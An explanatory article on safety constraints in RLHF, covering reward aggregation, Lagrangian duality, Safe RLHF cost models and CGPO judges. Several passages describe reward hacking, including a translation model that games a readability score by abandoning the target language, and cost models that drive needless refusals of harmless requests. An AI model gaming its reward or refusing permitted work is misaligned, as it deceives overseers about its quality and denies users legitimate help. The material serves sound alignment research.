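# Safety constraints with thresholds and cost models in language model training, compared with combined rewards

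## Training on several goals at once

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model so that people prefer its responses. In its basic form, it trains the model to raise a single score. Developers usually have several goals, such as helping the person who asked and doing no harm, and some requests put these in conflict. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. Detailed, orderly advice is the more helpful response, but a refusal is safer. Training on both goals needs a rule for such cases, and the usual one is to score each goal separately and add the scores.

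### From comparisons to a score

Researchers call the model being trained the policy, because it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and so to every possible response. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained OpenAI's GPT-3 in three steps that later work has largely kept. First, 40 contractors hired as labelers wrote example answers, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them, on about 13,000 prompts. Next, the labelers ranked several outputs for each of some 33,000 prompts, and the researchers used the rankings to train a second network, the reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns one number. Finally, the policy answered a further set of prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and an algorithm shifted the policy's probabilities towards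 answers with higher scores. Labelers preferred the output of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to that of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. Ouyang and colleagues note that these preferences are mostly those of their labelers and of the researchers themselves.

The contractors supplied comparisons, and the reward model has to produce numbers. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It ties the probability that a person prefers response A to response B to the difference between their scores:

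P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(score of B − score of A))

The reward model predicts a 50% chance that a person prefers one response to another when their scores are equal, 73% when the first leads by one point, and 95% when it leads by three. Training adjusts the model to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. The predictions depend only on the difference between scores, so adding ten points to every response to a prompt changes none of them. A reward model of this kind can therefore rank responses, but it has no zero point, no score at which a response starts to be acceptable. This hardly matters for helpfulness, but it matters a good deal when setting a limit on harm.

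The reward model is also only an approximation, built from a finite set of comparisons. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, a survey of the field, describe what happens under sustained pressure to raise the score. The policy drifts towards responses unlike any in the comparison data, where a high score no longer means that people would approve. Researchers call this reward hacking. RLHF holds the drift back with a penalty, so that training maximizes the average of

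reward − β × KL(policy, reference)

The reference model is usually a frozen copy of the policy from the end of the first step. KL, short for Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference model's, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalized. The training program computes the penalty for each token as β times the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's. A token that is now twice as likely under the policy as under the reference model adds about 0.69β to the penalty. Some recent methods omit the penalty. DAPO, a 2025 method for training on long chains of reasoning, drops it because the policy is expected to move far from its starting point during such training. This also removes the standard guard against reward hacking.

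### From a score to an update

The advantage of a response is its score minus the score the policy is expected to get on that prompt. A response that scores 7 has an advantage of 3 if the policy averages 4 on the prompt, and −2 if it averages 9. Training raises the probability of the tokens in the response when the advantage is positive and lowers it when the advantage is negative.

Algorithms differ in how they estimate the expected reward. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Ouyang and colleagues used, trains an extra network called the critic. The critic takes the prompt and the part of the response written so far and predicts the reward still to come, so PPO can compute a separate advantage for each token. PPO multiplies that advantage by the ratio between the token's new probability and its old one, and it clips the ratio to a narrow band around 1. With a band from 0.8 to 1.2,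 once the probability of a token with a positive advantage has risen by a fifth, raising it further doesn't improve the training objective. Without some limit of this kind, the updates would be far too large, and *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) uses clipping to prevent this.

PPO takes a lot of compute because it uses four models (policy, critic, reward model and reference model) and trains the first two. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the critic is typically as large as the policy. Shen and colleagues report that critics become unstable when rewards are sparse or only pass or fail.

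Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024 with its DeepSeekMath model, does not use a critic. The policy generates a group of responses to the same prompt, and each response's advantage is its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Four responses with scores of 2, 4, 4 and 6 have a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1.41, so their advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. GRPO keeps PPO's clipping and KL penalty. Dropping the critic reduces the sets of language-model weights in memory from three to two, not counting the reward model, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). But GRPO usually needs many more samples per prompt, because each response's advantage is calculated only by comparison with the rest of its group.

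GRPO subtracts the group's mean score from each response's score, so a safety test that all the responses pass, or all fail, has no influence on that update. GRPO also gives every token in a response the same advantage, so one dangerous sentence in an otherwise good answer gets the same credit as the rest.

### Adding up the scores

PPO and GRPO both take one number per response, so developers training on several goals must combine the scores before the update, a step called reward aggregation. They usually use a weighted sum, such as one weight times the helpfulness score plus another weight times the safety score. The survey by Shen and colleagues gives several examples of reward aggregation from large training runs. The developers of Kimi k1.5, a 2025 reasoning model, added a reward for response length to their main reward with an explicit weight, and those of QwQ, another reasoning model,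 combined automatic checks of mathematics and code with general reward models. People choose such weights by hand, and Dai and colleagues object that this makes it hard to adapt the method quickly to a new application.

Combined rewards have a more serious defect than the need for hand-tuning. A high score on one goal can offset a failure on another within the same response, which Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra (2026), in *RVPO*, call constraint neglect. In an invented example, responses are scored from 0 to 10 for helpfulness and for safety. Response A gives a full answer that includes a dangerous passage, and scores 9 for helpfulness and 1 for safety. Response B gives a cautious partial answer and scores 5 on both. With equal weights, each response totals 10 and gets the same advantage, so training does not favour B.

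Giving safety more weight means that a response needs more helpfulness to make up for each point of safety it lacks. If safety counts double, B wins by 15 to 11, but a third response with 9 for helpfulness and 3 for safety also scores 15 and ties with B. A helpful enough response can always make up for lower safety in this way, until the weight on safety is so large that nothing else counts. Above a weight of 10 in this example, a single point of safety outweighs the whole helpfulness scale, and a flat refusal beats a very good answer that scores one point lower on safety.

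### When one score drowns out another

The example so far has assumed that the weights reflect how much each goal influences the update, but with raw scores they often don't. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) derives how strongly each goal's score correlates with the advantage when GRPO simply adds the scores. If the scores vary independently, the correlation is the standard deviation of that goal's score divided by the standard deviation of the total. The paper illustrates this with two simulated rewards that have the same mean and standard deviations of 1 and 5. The total then has a standard deviation of about 5.1, so by this formula the first reward has a correlation of 0.20 with the advantage and the second 0.98. The update follows the second reward almost exclusively, even though the weights are equal. The formula is exact only for infinitely large groups, and in a real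 group of eight or sixteen responses the correlation fluctuates around the value it gives.

Ichihara and colleagues saw the same thing in translation. They trained small language models to translate English into Japanese with two scores, one for accuracy and one for how easy the Japanese is to read. In the run for which they plot the spread of each score, readability varied more than accuracy throughout. Under GRPO, one model, Llama-3.2-3B, learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually to avoid Japanese. One of its outputs is a plain English sentence that scored 0.99 for readability and 0.57 for accuracy. When the task was to translate into Chinese, 68.7% of the trained model's outputs were not in Chinese, compared with 14.7% before training. The figure was 70.7% with a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation, so the division is not the cause.

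Their remedy is to standardize each score across the group before adding, so that every goal's scores have the same spread. That reduced the non-Chinese share to 5.6%. However, the readability score had an obvious flaw, since it gave good marks to text in the wrong language, and fixing this also worked. Adding a heavy penalty for non-Chinese output to the readability score reduced the share to 1.2% with ordinary GRPO and 0.6% with the standardized version. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the score with the wider spread dominates, but weaker evidence about how much damage this does when each score is sound. It also tested only models of about 3 billion parameters and two goals at a time, with automatic judges instead of people.

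A limit of standardizing that matters more for safety is that it gives all goals equal influence. Ichihara and colleagues themselves warn that this can be wrong when priorities are unequal, as with safety and style. Standardizing also lets a high score on one goal offset a low score on another. A response two standard deviations above the group mean on helpfulness and two below on safety averages zero, the same as a response at the mean on both. Montero and colleagues make this criticism of GDPO, a 2026 method that standardizes in the same way.

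### Two ways out of the sum

One remedy is to remove harm from the combined reward and limit it with a constraint. A separate network, the cost model, scores how harmful each response is, and the developer sets a threshold for the average score. The developer then trains the policy to be as helpful as possible while keeping the average within the threshold, so extra helpfulness cannot make up for exceeding it.

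The other remedy still gives each response a single overall score but lowers it when the response's scores on the different goals are uneven. Response A, with 9 and 1, loses points, while response B, with 5 and 5, keeps its full score. RVPO, Montero and colleagues' method, works this way and needs neither a threshold nor a separate cost model.

Constraints are the much older idea. Reinforcement learning usually models problems as Markov decision processes, in which an agent takes actions to move between states and collects rewards. A constrained Markov decision process, which researchers usually credit to a 1999 book by Eitan Altman, adds costs and sets a limit on each. The best policy is the one with the highest expected reward among those that keep the expected total of every cost at or below its limit. Linear programming can find this policy for small problems with fully known dynamics,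 but it can't handle neural networks with thousands of parameters or more.

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) brought the idea to such networks in *Constrained Policy Optimization*. They were concerned with machines that learn by trial and error near people, such as an industrial robot arm that could damage itself or hurt somebody before it has learned its task. It can be easier to give such a machine a reward and a separate limit than to design one reward that also produces safe behaviour, and the limit has to hold during training as well as at the end. At each update, their algorithm estimates from samples how a change in the policy would affect reward and cost, then takes the small step that most improves the estimated reward while keeping the estimated cost within the limit. They proved a bound on how far one such step can exceed the limit and tested the algorithm on simulated walking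 robots.

The bound does not apply directly to language models. It contains the factor 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor for future costs. Shen and colleagues report that language-model training normally does not discount the return, so γ = 1 and the factor is infinite.

*Safe RLHF*, first released as a preprint in 2023, applied the constraint to language models. As far as Dai and colleagues knew, it was the first method to combine constrained reinforcement learning with RLHF. The update uses another long-standing technique, the Lagrange multiplier, which is a weight on the cost that rises while the policy's cost exceeds the threshold and falls otherwise. Each update therefore still uses a weighted sum of helpfulness and harm, but the threshold and the measured cost determine the weight, so nobody has to pick it by hand.

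## Safety as a constraint instead of a term in a sum

When training under a constraint still uses a weighted sum at every update, the constraint is, in theory, nearly equivalent to choosing a fixed weight. Under fairly mild conditions, every achievable limit on average harm has a fixed weight that leads to the same policy. The two approaches differ because nobody knows that weight in advance, and because in some problems no fixed weight leads to the same policy.

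### The constrained problem

Let r(x, y) be the reward model's score for response y to prompt x, and c(x, y) the cost model's score, which is positive for harmful responses and negative for safe ones. With a threshold d, the training problem is

maximize: average of r(x, y) − β × KL(policy, reference)

subject to: average of c(x, y) ≤ d

Both averages run over the training prompts and the policy's responses to them, so the limit is an expected-cost constraint. A developer might prefer to hold every response to the limit. Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, start from that stricter version with d = 0. It is hard to solve with neural networks because every response the policy could give would have to comply, so they limit the average instead, as many earlier researchers did. This constraint is weaker, because the average can stay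 within the limit while many individual responses exceed it.

### From the limit to a weight

With the Lagrange multiplier written as λ, which cannot be negative, the objective and the constraint combine into the Lagrangian:

L(policy, λ) = average of r − β × KL(policy, reference) − λ × (average of c − d)

Suppose one player chooses the policy to make L as large as possible, and an opponent then chooses λ to make L as small as possible. If the average cost exceeds d, the opponent can raise λ and push L down without limit. If the average cost is below d, the opponent's best choice is λ = 0, which leaves the original objective. The first player therefore has to solve the constrained problem.

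Now reverse the order and fix λ first. The term λd no longer depends on the policy, so what remains is ordinary RLHF with r − λc as the reward. If the policy can be any distribution over responses, the solution has a closed form. For each prompt, it is

π_λ(y) = π_ref(y) × exp((r(y) − λc(y)) / β) / Z

where π_ref is the reference model's probability and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, solve this formula for r − λc and substitute the result into the objective for that prompt. The objective becomes

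β log Z − β × KL(policy, π_λ)

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the policy equals π_λ, so π_λ is the unique best choice.

The formula makes λ an exchange rate, so one extra point of cost cancels λ extra points of helpfulness. If one response is more helpful than another by Δr and more harmful by Δc, the formula multiplies the ratio of its probability to the other's by exp((Δr − λΔc)/β).

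It remains to find the right λ. The dual function D(λ) is the largest value of L that any policy can reach at that λ. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, derive it explicitly and use it to find λ before they train the model. In the present notation, it is

D(λ) = β × average of log Z + λd

D(λ) is never lower than the best value of the constrained problem, because the last term of L never reduces the value of a policy within the limit. The aim is therefore to minimize D over λ. D is convex, and its slope at λ is d minus the average cost under π_λ. Raising λ therefore lowers D as long as the average cost exceeds d, which gives the usual update for the multiplier. At the minimum, either the average cost equals d or λ is zero because the limit makes no difference. If the smallest D equals the best constrained value,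 the problem has no duality gap, and the solution maximizes a weighted sum whose weight was found by the optimization.

### A worked example

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, all equally likely under the reference model, with β = 1 and d = 0. A refusal has a reward of 0 and a cost of −2, safe help has a reward of 1 and a cost of −1, and harmful help has a reward of 2 and a cost of +2. The closed form gives the policy's probabilities, which for λ = 0 are in the ratio 1 : 2.72 : 7.39.

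| Reward for harmful help | λ | Refusal | Safe help | Harmful help | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 9% | 24% | 67% | 0.91 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 20% | 40% | 40% | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 47% | 47% | 6% | −1.28 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 12% | 23% | 64% | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.61 | 24% | 35% | 41% | 0 |

Without a penalty on cost (λ = 0), the average cost is 0.91. Meeting the limit of 0 requires a λ of about 0.33. At that weight, the policy has an average reward of 1.20 and a KL penalty of 0.04, so the objective is 1.16. The dual function is 1.31 at λ = 0 and 1.66 at λ = 1, but at this λ it is also 1.16, so there is no duality gap.

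The policy meets the constraint even though 40% of its responses are harmful, because the negative costs of refusals and safe help exactly balance the costs of the harmful responses. Helpfulness still offsets harm within a response. At λ = 0.33, one extra point of helpfulness almost makes up for three extra points of cost, so safe and harmful help are about equally likely. Constraint neglect therefore persists in the individual updates, and the constraint only limits how much harm this neglect can add to the average. A limit on every response would rule out harmful help and leave 73% safe help and 27% refusals. With an average limit, the developer can lower d to −1.28, which raises λ to 1 and reduces harmful help to 6%, but the policy then refuses 47% of the time.

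The last two rows show that a fixed weight doesn't adjust when the reward changes. Suppose the reward for harmful help rises to 3, perhaps because the developer has retrained the reward model. If λ stays at 0.33, the average cost climbs to 0.81, almost as high as it was with no penalty. Under a constraint, the excess cost raises λ to about 0.61, which brings the average back to 0. The harmful share is still 41%, because the constraint limits only the average cost.

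### When the right weight exists

The gap is zero in the example, as it is for a broad class of constrained problems, including ones where an agent takes many steps. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved this general result in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*. Their proof requires bounded rewards and costs, and at least one policy that stays strictly within every limit, which is known as Slater's condition. In the example, a policy that always refuses has a cost of −2, so any threshold above −2 satisfies Slater's condition. A threshold of exactly −2 does not. Only constant refusal would comply with that threshold, and no finite λ produces it, because the closed form gives every response some probability.

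The result isn't obvious, because expected reward in a multi-step problem is not a concave function of the policy. The proof shows that any two policies can be mixed into a third that visits each state and takes each action at a rate between theirs, so its reward and cost also lie between theirs. The graph of the best achievable reward against the limit is therefore concave, and a straight line can touch it at any point without crossing it. The slope of that line is the multiplier λ, which measures how much the objective would improve, per unit, if the developer relaxed the limit slightly. Paternain and colleagues conclude that fixed weights and thresholds produce the same set of best trade-offs, although the relation between a weight and the limit it achieves is not simple.

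The theorem assumes that the environment's transition probabilities are fixed. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives a small example in which a transition probability can lie anywhere in a range. This creates a duality gap, which disappears exactly when the range shrinks to a single value.

### Limited policies

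The proof requires every mixture of two policies to be available as a policy. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026) note in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* that the objective is concave only when the search covers all distributions over responses. Training searches over a network's parameters instead, and the objective is not concave in those parameters. Averaging the parameters of two networks generally doesn't produce a network that behaves like a mixture of the two.

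Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, give a minimal case in which every fixed weight fails. The task is to choose x between 0 and π/2 to minimize the loss, cos x, while keeping sin x at or below a limit. With a limit of 0.5, the answer is x = π/6, where the loss is 0.87. Minimizing cos x + w sin x never gives this answer for any fixed weight w. If w is below 1, the minimum is at x = π/2, where sin x is 1 and exceeds the limit. If w is above 1, the minimum is at x = 0, where the loss is 1, higher than necessary. If w is 1, these two points tie. A Lagrangian method found the right answer at each limit that Ramirez and colleagues tried, from 0.1 to 0.8, but only after they damped the changes in the multiplier.

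Choosing x = 0 half the time and x = π/2 the other half gives an average sin x of 0.5, which meets the limit, and an average loss of 0.5, which is lower than 0.87. A weight of 1 is consistent with this mixture. The gap therefore comes from allowing only a single value of x.

This matters less for a large network the more distributions it can represent. Paternain and colleagues proved that the gap is at most proportional to the error with which the network can approximate an arbitrary policy. They tested this on a simulated agent that had to reach a goal while avoiding an unsafe bridge with 99% probability. The gap grew when they made the agent treat larger blocks of the map as one place, and with very large blocks the agent failed to learn a successful policy. Language models are very flexible, which suggests a small gap, but the bound gives no usable number for them because it is infinite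 without discounting, as is Achiam and colleagues' bound.

### Solutions that have to be random

Even when the gap is zero, the right weight may not identify the right policy. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which an agent moves between a base and two sites. From the base it must go to one of the sites, and from a site it can stay or return to the base. It has to spend at least a third of its time at each site and otherwise as much as possible at the base. Choosing among the permitted moves with equal probability solves the problem. A combined reward would instead give the agent 1 point for each step at the base and a fixed number of points for each step at a site. If both sites are worth less than 1, the agent returns to the base whenever it can and spends too little time at the sites. If one site is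 worth more than 1 and more than the other, the agent stays there for good. The correct weights make both sites worth exactly 1, but then every policy earns the same reward, including those that spend too little time at a site.

In *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), Csaba Szepesvári explains why maximizing the combined reward r − λc can return a policy that breaks the limit, even with the optimal λ. A problem with a single reward always has an optimal policy that never randomizes, but some constrained problems have only randomized solutions. He compares this to rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who plays all three moves equally often, every strategy has the same expected winnings, but only playing at random is safe if the opponent can adapt. Szepesvári uses the result to argue against the strong form of Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, which holds that one reward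 is enough to express any goal. *Reward Is Enough for Convex MDPs* supports his argument by showing that no reward that depends only on the current state and action can express every problem in a wider class that includes constrained ones.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues respond by training a policy that takes the multipliers as an input, and they keep updating the multipliers while the agent operates. The agent then switches between behaviours, and its average over time meets the limits. Averaging all the policies from training would also work, but with neural networks this means storing every version.

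RLHF is largely protected from this problem by its KL penalty. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues note that the difficulty disappears when only one policy maximizes the Lagrangian, and with β above zero the closed form gives exactly one policy for each λ. The protection weakens as β shrinks. With β = 0.01 in the three-response example, harmful help makes up 98% of responses at λ = 0.32 and less than 1% at λ = 0.35. A fixed weight would have to be accurate to about a hundredth, and an adjustable one could swing between the extremes. A varied set of prompts should soften the effect, because the switch comes at a different λ for each prompt. But methods that drop the KL penalty, as DAPO does, lose the guarantee of a single maximizing policy, which the theory relies on.

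GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation also departs from the theory. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* that the standard deviation of a combined score depends on λ, so changing the weight on one cost also rescales the reward and every other cost in the update.

### The case for a well-tuned weight

A developer who tries enough weights can often reach the same policy as one who sets a threshold. In the three-response example, fixing λ at 0.33 by hand gives exactly the constrained solution. Ramirez and colleagues prove the same for convex problems in general and accept that moderate tuning is often adequate in practice. They object to the work of finding the weight and to what happens to the requirement during the search.

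Ramirez and colleagues trained a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. They tried 20 fixed weights spread over six orders of magnitude, but none brought the average within a percentage point of the target. The 14 smallest weights left it at 54% or less, and the six largest raised it to 75% or more. When they used the same 20 values as step sizes for the multiplier, 15 runs hit the target. The classifier then reached 84% accuracy, compared with 74% for the fixed weight that came closest to the target. Ramirez and colleagues concede that a finer search might have found a suitable weight between two of their values. But each attempt is a full training run, and a systematic search took seven runs in a second task, which required a network to set half of its parameters to zero. These were small models that trained in seconds or minutes, so the results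 show how difficult the search can be but not how a language model would behave. Dai and colleagues compared several fixed weights with an adjustable one on a language model.

A second argument for thresholds does not depend on experiments. A threshold sets a limit on harm that others can check a model against. With a fixed weight in a combined reward, others can still measure the resulting harm, but they have no stated limit to compare it with. Relaxing a threshold is also a visible decision, whereas lowering a weight relaxes the requirement in a way that can pass for routine tuning.

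This argument is strongest when the limit has a meaning of its own. Ramirez and colleagues recommend constraints only for non-negotiable requirements, and consider a penalty more natural for soft preferences and for proxy measures without a clear threshold. A learned harm score is a proxy. If the developer retrains the cost model and its scores shift, a threshold of 0 permits a different amount of harm, just as a fixed weight does when the reward model changes. The threshold is more useful than a tuned weight only if zero marks a real boundary between safe and harmful responses, and comparisons between responses cannot establish that boundary.

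## Training the cost model

Dai and colleagues collected labels marking single responses as safe or harmful, as well as comparisons between responses, and trained the cost model on both. The labels set the boundary between safe and harmful responses at a cost of zero, and the comparisons rank the responses on either side of it.

### Labels and rankings

In the first stage, the annotators read a prompt with one response and checked the response against 14 categories of harm, including hate speech, violence, financial crime, privacy violation and self-harm. They labeled the response "safe" only if it posed no risk in any category. In the serial-killer example, only the refusal gets a safe label. In the second stage, they ranked two responses to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, ignoring the other quality each time.

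The categories and the two-stage method come from BeaverTails, an earlier dataset of human judgements about question-and-answer pairs. PKU-SafeRLHF, a related public dataset, is still in use. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) uses about 74,000 examples from it for training and 7,000 for testing.

If annotators gave only one overall preference, each would have to decide how much harm a helpful answer may do, and their decisions would differ. To test this, Dai and colleagues had the first round's responses annotated again with a single overall preference. Annotators agreed with each other 61.65% of the time, compared with 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety when the questions were separate. The researchers also inspected a tenth of the work and approved at least 90% of the separate judgements but less than 80% of the overall ones.

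The gain in agreement is modest, since two people choosing at random between two responses would agree half the time. Annotators also had trouble understanding the two artificially separated questions, so the researchers wrote a guide for each stage. Of about 200 candidates, they kept only 70, all of whom had matched the researchers' answers at least 90% of the time. The labels therefore reflect the researchers' definition of harm as much as the annotators' views.

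### The loss

The cost model starts as LLaMA-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model. Dai and colleagues replaced its final layer, which predicts the next token, with one that returns a single number. In each training pair, w is the more harmful response and l the less harmful one. The sign s is +1 for a response with a harmful label and −1 for one with a safe label. With C for the cost and σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), the loss for the pair is

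−log σ(C(w) − C(l)) − log σ(s_w × C(w)) − log σ(s_l × C(l))

The first term is the Bradley-Terry loss, applied to harm instead of quality. It is small when the more harmful response has the higher cost. The other two terms are small when each cost has the right sign.

If the harmful response in a pair has a cost of 2 and the safe one a cost of −1, the three terms of the loss are 0.05, 0.13 and 0.31, which add up to 0.49. Adding 3 to both costs doesn't change the difference between them, so the first term stays the same, but the safe response now has a cost of 2 and the total rises to 2.18. If the model were trained only on rankings, this shift would not change its loss.

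Dai and colleagues interpret the sign terms as additional comparisons. For every prompt, they imagine a response exactly on the border between safe and harmful, with a cost of zero. A harmful label then means that the actual response is worse than the imagined one, which has probability σ(C) under the Bradley-Terry model. A safe label means that it is better, which has probability σ(−C). Nobody has to write the borderline response, because only its cost enters the formula.

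This common reference point matters because the constraint averages costs over many prompts. Rankings only compare responses to the same prompt, so a model trained on them alone can arbitrarily score every response to one prompt higher than every response to another. In *The Perfect Blend*, Xu, Helenowski and colleagues (2024) describe this problem with ordinary reward models and correct it by scoring each response against a baseline response to the same prompt.

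Taken alone, the sign terms push the cost of a response towards log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the share of annotators who would call it harmful, so a cost of zero means an even split. If one annotator in ten would call the response harmful, the cost is about −2.2, well on the safe side. The ranking term moves costs away from these values, so a cost of 4 doesn't mean twice the harm of a cost of 2, although the average in the constraint treats it that way. Dai and colleagues also penalize the squared costs. Without that penalty, a model that already had every sign and ranking right could keep reducing its loss by scaling up its costs.

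### Accuracy by round

Dai and colleagues ran the whole procedure three times, each time collecting responses from the latest policy and training new reward and cost models. They also trained a unified pair of models on balanced data from all three rounds. These 2023 results come from 7-billion-parameter models, so they are not a guide to what a cost model could achieve today.

| Accuracy | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Unified |
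|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, ranking | 78.13% | 75.73% | 77.32% | 73.95% |
| Cost model, ranking | 74.47% | 76.07% | 74.17% | 70.44% |
| Cost model, safe or harmful | 95.62% | 84.54% | 85.88% | 85.83% |

Annotator disagreement limits how high the ranking figures can go, so they are better than they look. If two independent annotators agree on 66.53% of pairs, no model can match one annotator's choice on more than about 79% of them. This assumes that the 66.53% agreement on safety refers to rankings, as the comparison with overall preferences suggests. If so, the cost models from all three rounds came within five percentage points of the limit.

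The fall in classification accuracy after the first round is harder to interpret, because the responses changed. In the first round, both responses were harmful in 44% of the pairs. By the third, both were safe in 83% of the pairs, and about 89% of responses across all pairs were safe. If the third-round test set had the same mix, a model that labeled every response safe would have been more accurate than the cost model. Accuracy alone is therefore a poor measure of a cost model used on a fairly safe policy. Evaluating one requires both the share of harmful responses it catches and the share of safe responses it flags.

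Two further experiments each removed one part of the loss. A model trained only on the first round's harmlessness rankings predicted 69.5% of rankings correctly but only 55.4% of safety labels. Its scores for safe and harmful responses overlapped so much that no threshold could separate them. The boundary therefore came from the safety labels, which also seem to have improved ranking accuracy by about five percentage points.

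In the other experiment, Dai and colleagues dropped the rankings. They trained a safety classifier and used its logits, the raw scores normally converted into probabilities, as the cost. The resulting policy improved much less on harmlessness than the one trained with the full cost model. A classifier also has a meaningful zero, so a missing boundary can't explain the result. Dai and colleagues argue that rankings give the policy a direction to move in. Training a classifier does little to separate mildly harmful responses from very harmful ones, since both carry the same label.

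### Other sources of a cost

Instead of training a cost model in this way, developers can use a rule, such as a search for banned strings, or ask a language model to judge each response. They can also use a moderation classifier, a model trained to flag unsafe text. What the average cost means depends on which method they use.

| Source of the cost | Range | Zero means | The average means |
|---|---|---|---|
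| Rankings only | any number | nothing | nothing fixed across prompts |
| Safe RLHF cost model | any number | border between safe and harmful | balance of positive and negative scores |
| Classifier logit | any number | even odds of harm | average log-odds of harm |
| Classifier probability | 0 to 1 | certainly safe | expected share of harmful responses, if the probabilities are accurate |
| Rule or yes/no judge | 0 or 1 | no violation | share of responses that break the rule |

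The scale used for costs can matter as much as the classifier that produces them. Suppose a classifier gives one response a 0.1% chance of being harmful and another a 90% chance. Their logits are about −6.9 and 2.2, which average −2.4, well below a limit of zero. The probabilities themselves average 45%. Extreme confidence that one response is safe can make up for the other response only on the logit scale.

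A developer who has only rankings can still set a relative limit. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* sets one for helpfulness by requiring the policy to close 70% of the gap between the reference policy's average score and a greedy policy's. Such a limit defines how much the policy must improve on an existing model, but not whether the result is acceptable.

Xu and colleagues at Meta used yes-or-no judges in their method, Constrained Generative Policy Optimization (CGPO). Some judges are rules that match strings or run code. Others are language models that check for safety violations, factual errors or needless refusals. If a response fails any judge that applies to it, one version of CGPO sets its reward to 0, however helpful it is. Otherwise the reward is the estimated probability that the response beats the baseline response. Every response is supposed to pass,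 which is stricter than a limit on the average, and the method needs no multiplier.

The drawback is that CGPO treats slight and severe violations alike. If every response in a batch fails, they all get a reward of 0, and the update contains no information about which was least bad. Wrongly judging a response to be a violation also cancels its whole reward, whereas a small error in a continuous cost changes the reward only slightly.

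Xu and colleagues introduced the judges mainly to stop reward hacking and chose them to cover known weaknesses of each reward model. For example, the reward model for harmless chat prompts sometimes scored refusals highly, so they added a judge for needless refusals. In their experiments with a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, coding scores eventually dropped sharply with ordinary PPO training but kept rising with CGPO. This result may not carry over to safety, because running code is a far more reliable test than asking a language model whether an answer is dangerous.

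A developer who uses an existing moderation classifier doesn't have to collect labels, but has to accept a definition of harm that someone else chose. In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) compared the classifier WildGuard with human evaluators on responses from four trained policies. For each policy, the share of responses that WildGuard rated safe was within four percentage points of the share that humans rated safe. This is encouraging for measuring averages, but training uses the score of each response, and errors on individual responses can cancel out in an average.

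### Keywords or a misplaced zero

Pandit and colleagues argue that Safe RLHF's cost model reacts to alarming words rather than to a response's meaning. In one example, a novelist asks how a character could pick a lock. The response says this is impossible without a lockpick and suggests calling a locksmith. Human annotators labeled the response safe, but the cost model flagged it. The cost model also flagged a plain refusal to help extract data from government databases, apparently because the refusal described the practice as "dangerous and unethical". A policy trained against such a model would learn to avoid whole subjects and even explaining its refusals.

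The cost model performed very poorly when Pandit and colleagues tested it. On 1,000 responses from the Safe RLHF test data, it caught all 534 harmful ones but also flagged 422 of the 466 safe ones. Its accuracy was 57.8%, compared with the 84% to 96% that Dai and colleagues reported. Pandit and colleagues also used XSTest, a benchmark with 250 harmless prompts that contain alarming words and 200 harmful prompts. Human evaluators accepted 221 of the Safe RLHF policy's responses to the harmless prompts, while the cost model accepted 18.

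Keyword sensitivity may not be the whole explanation. The model catches every harmful response but also flags nine out of ten safe ones, as if its cut-off were in the wrong place. Pandit and colleagues list its scores for four responses to tricky prompts, and all four lie between 0.68 and 0.84, whereas Dai and colleagues plotted costs on an axis from −20 to 20. The one response that humans labelled unsafe has the highest score, so a higher cut-off would separate it from the other three. Four examples are weak evidence, but the gap between 57.8% and Dai and colleagues' figures is large enough to suspect a difference in scaling or set-up. To isolate the effect of keywords, a tester could score pairs of responses that say the same thing with and without the alarming words. Before relying on any released cost model, a developer should also score a few hundred labelled responses and check that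 zero separates the safe ones from the unsafe ones.

Pandit and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason for the false alarms, but their calculations misapply Dai and colleagues' loss. When two responses are both safe, the ranking term still pushes up the cost of the less safe one. Because five responses yield ten comparisons but only five labels, Pandit and colleagues count the rankings twice as heavily as the labels. With the safer response's cost fixed at −0.9, the other's then ends up at about 0.1, on the harmful side. In Dai and colleagues' loss, however, every comparison has its own two sign terms, so labels count as often as rankings, and the same calculation gives −0.45, which is still safe. Pandit and colleagues also calculate a loss of 12.2 for a correctly ordered pair with costs of −0.92 and 2.61, but they enter the two responses in reverse, and the correct loss is 0.44. The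 evidence against the cost model is therefore the test results, not the form of the loss.

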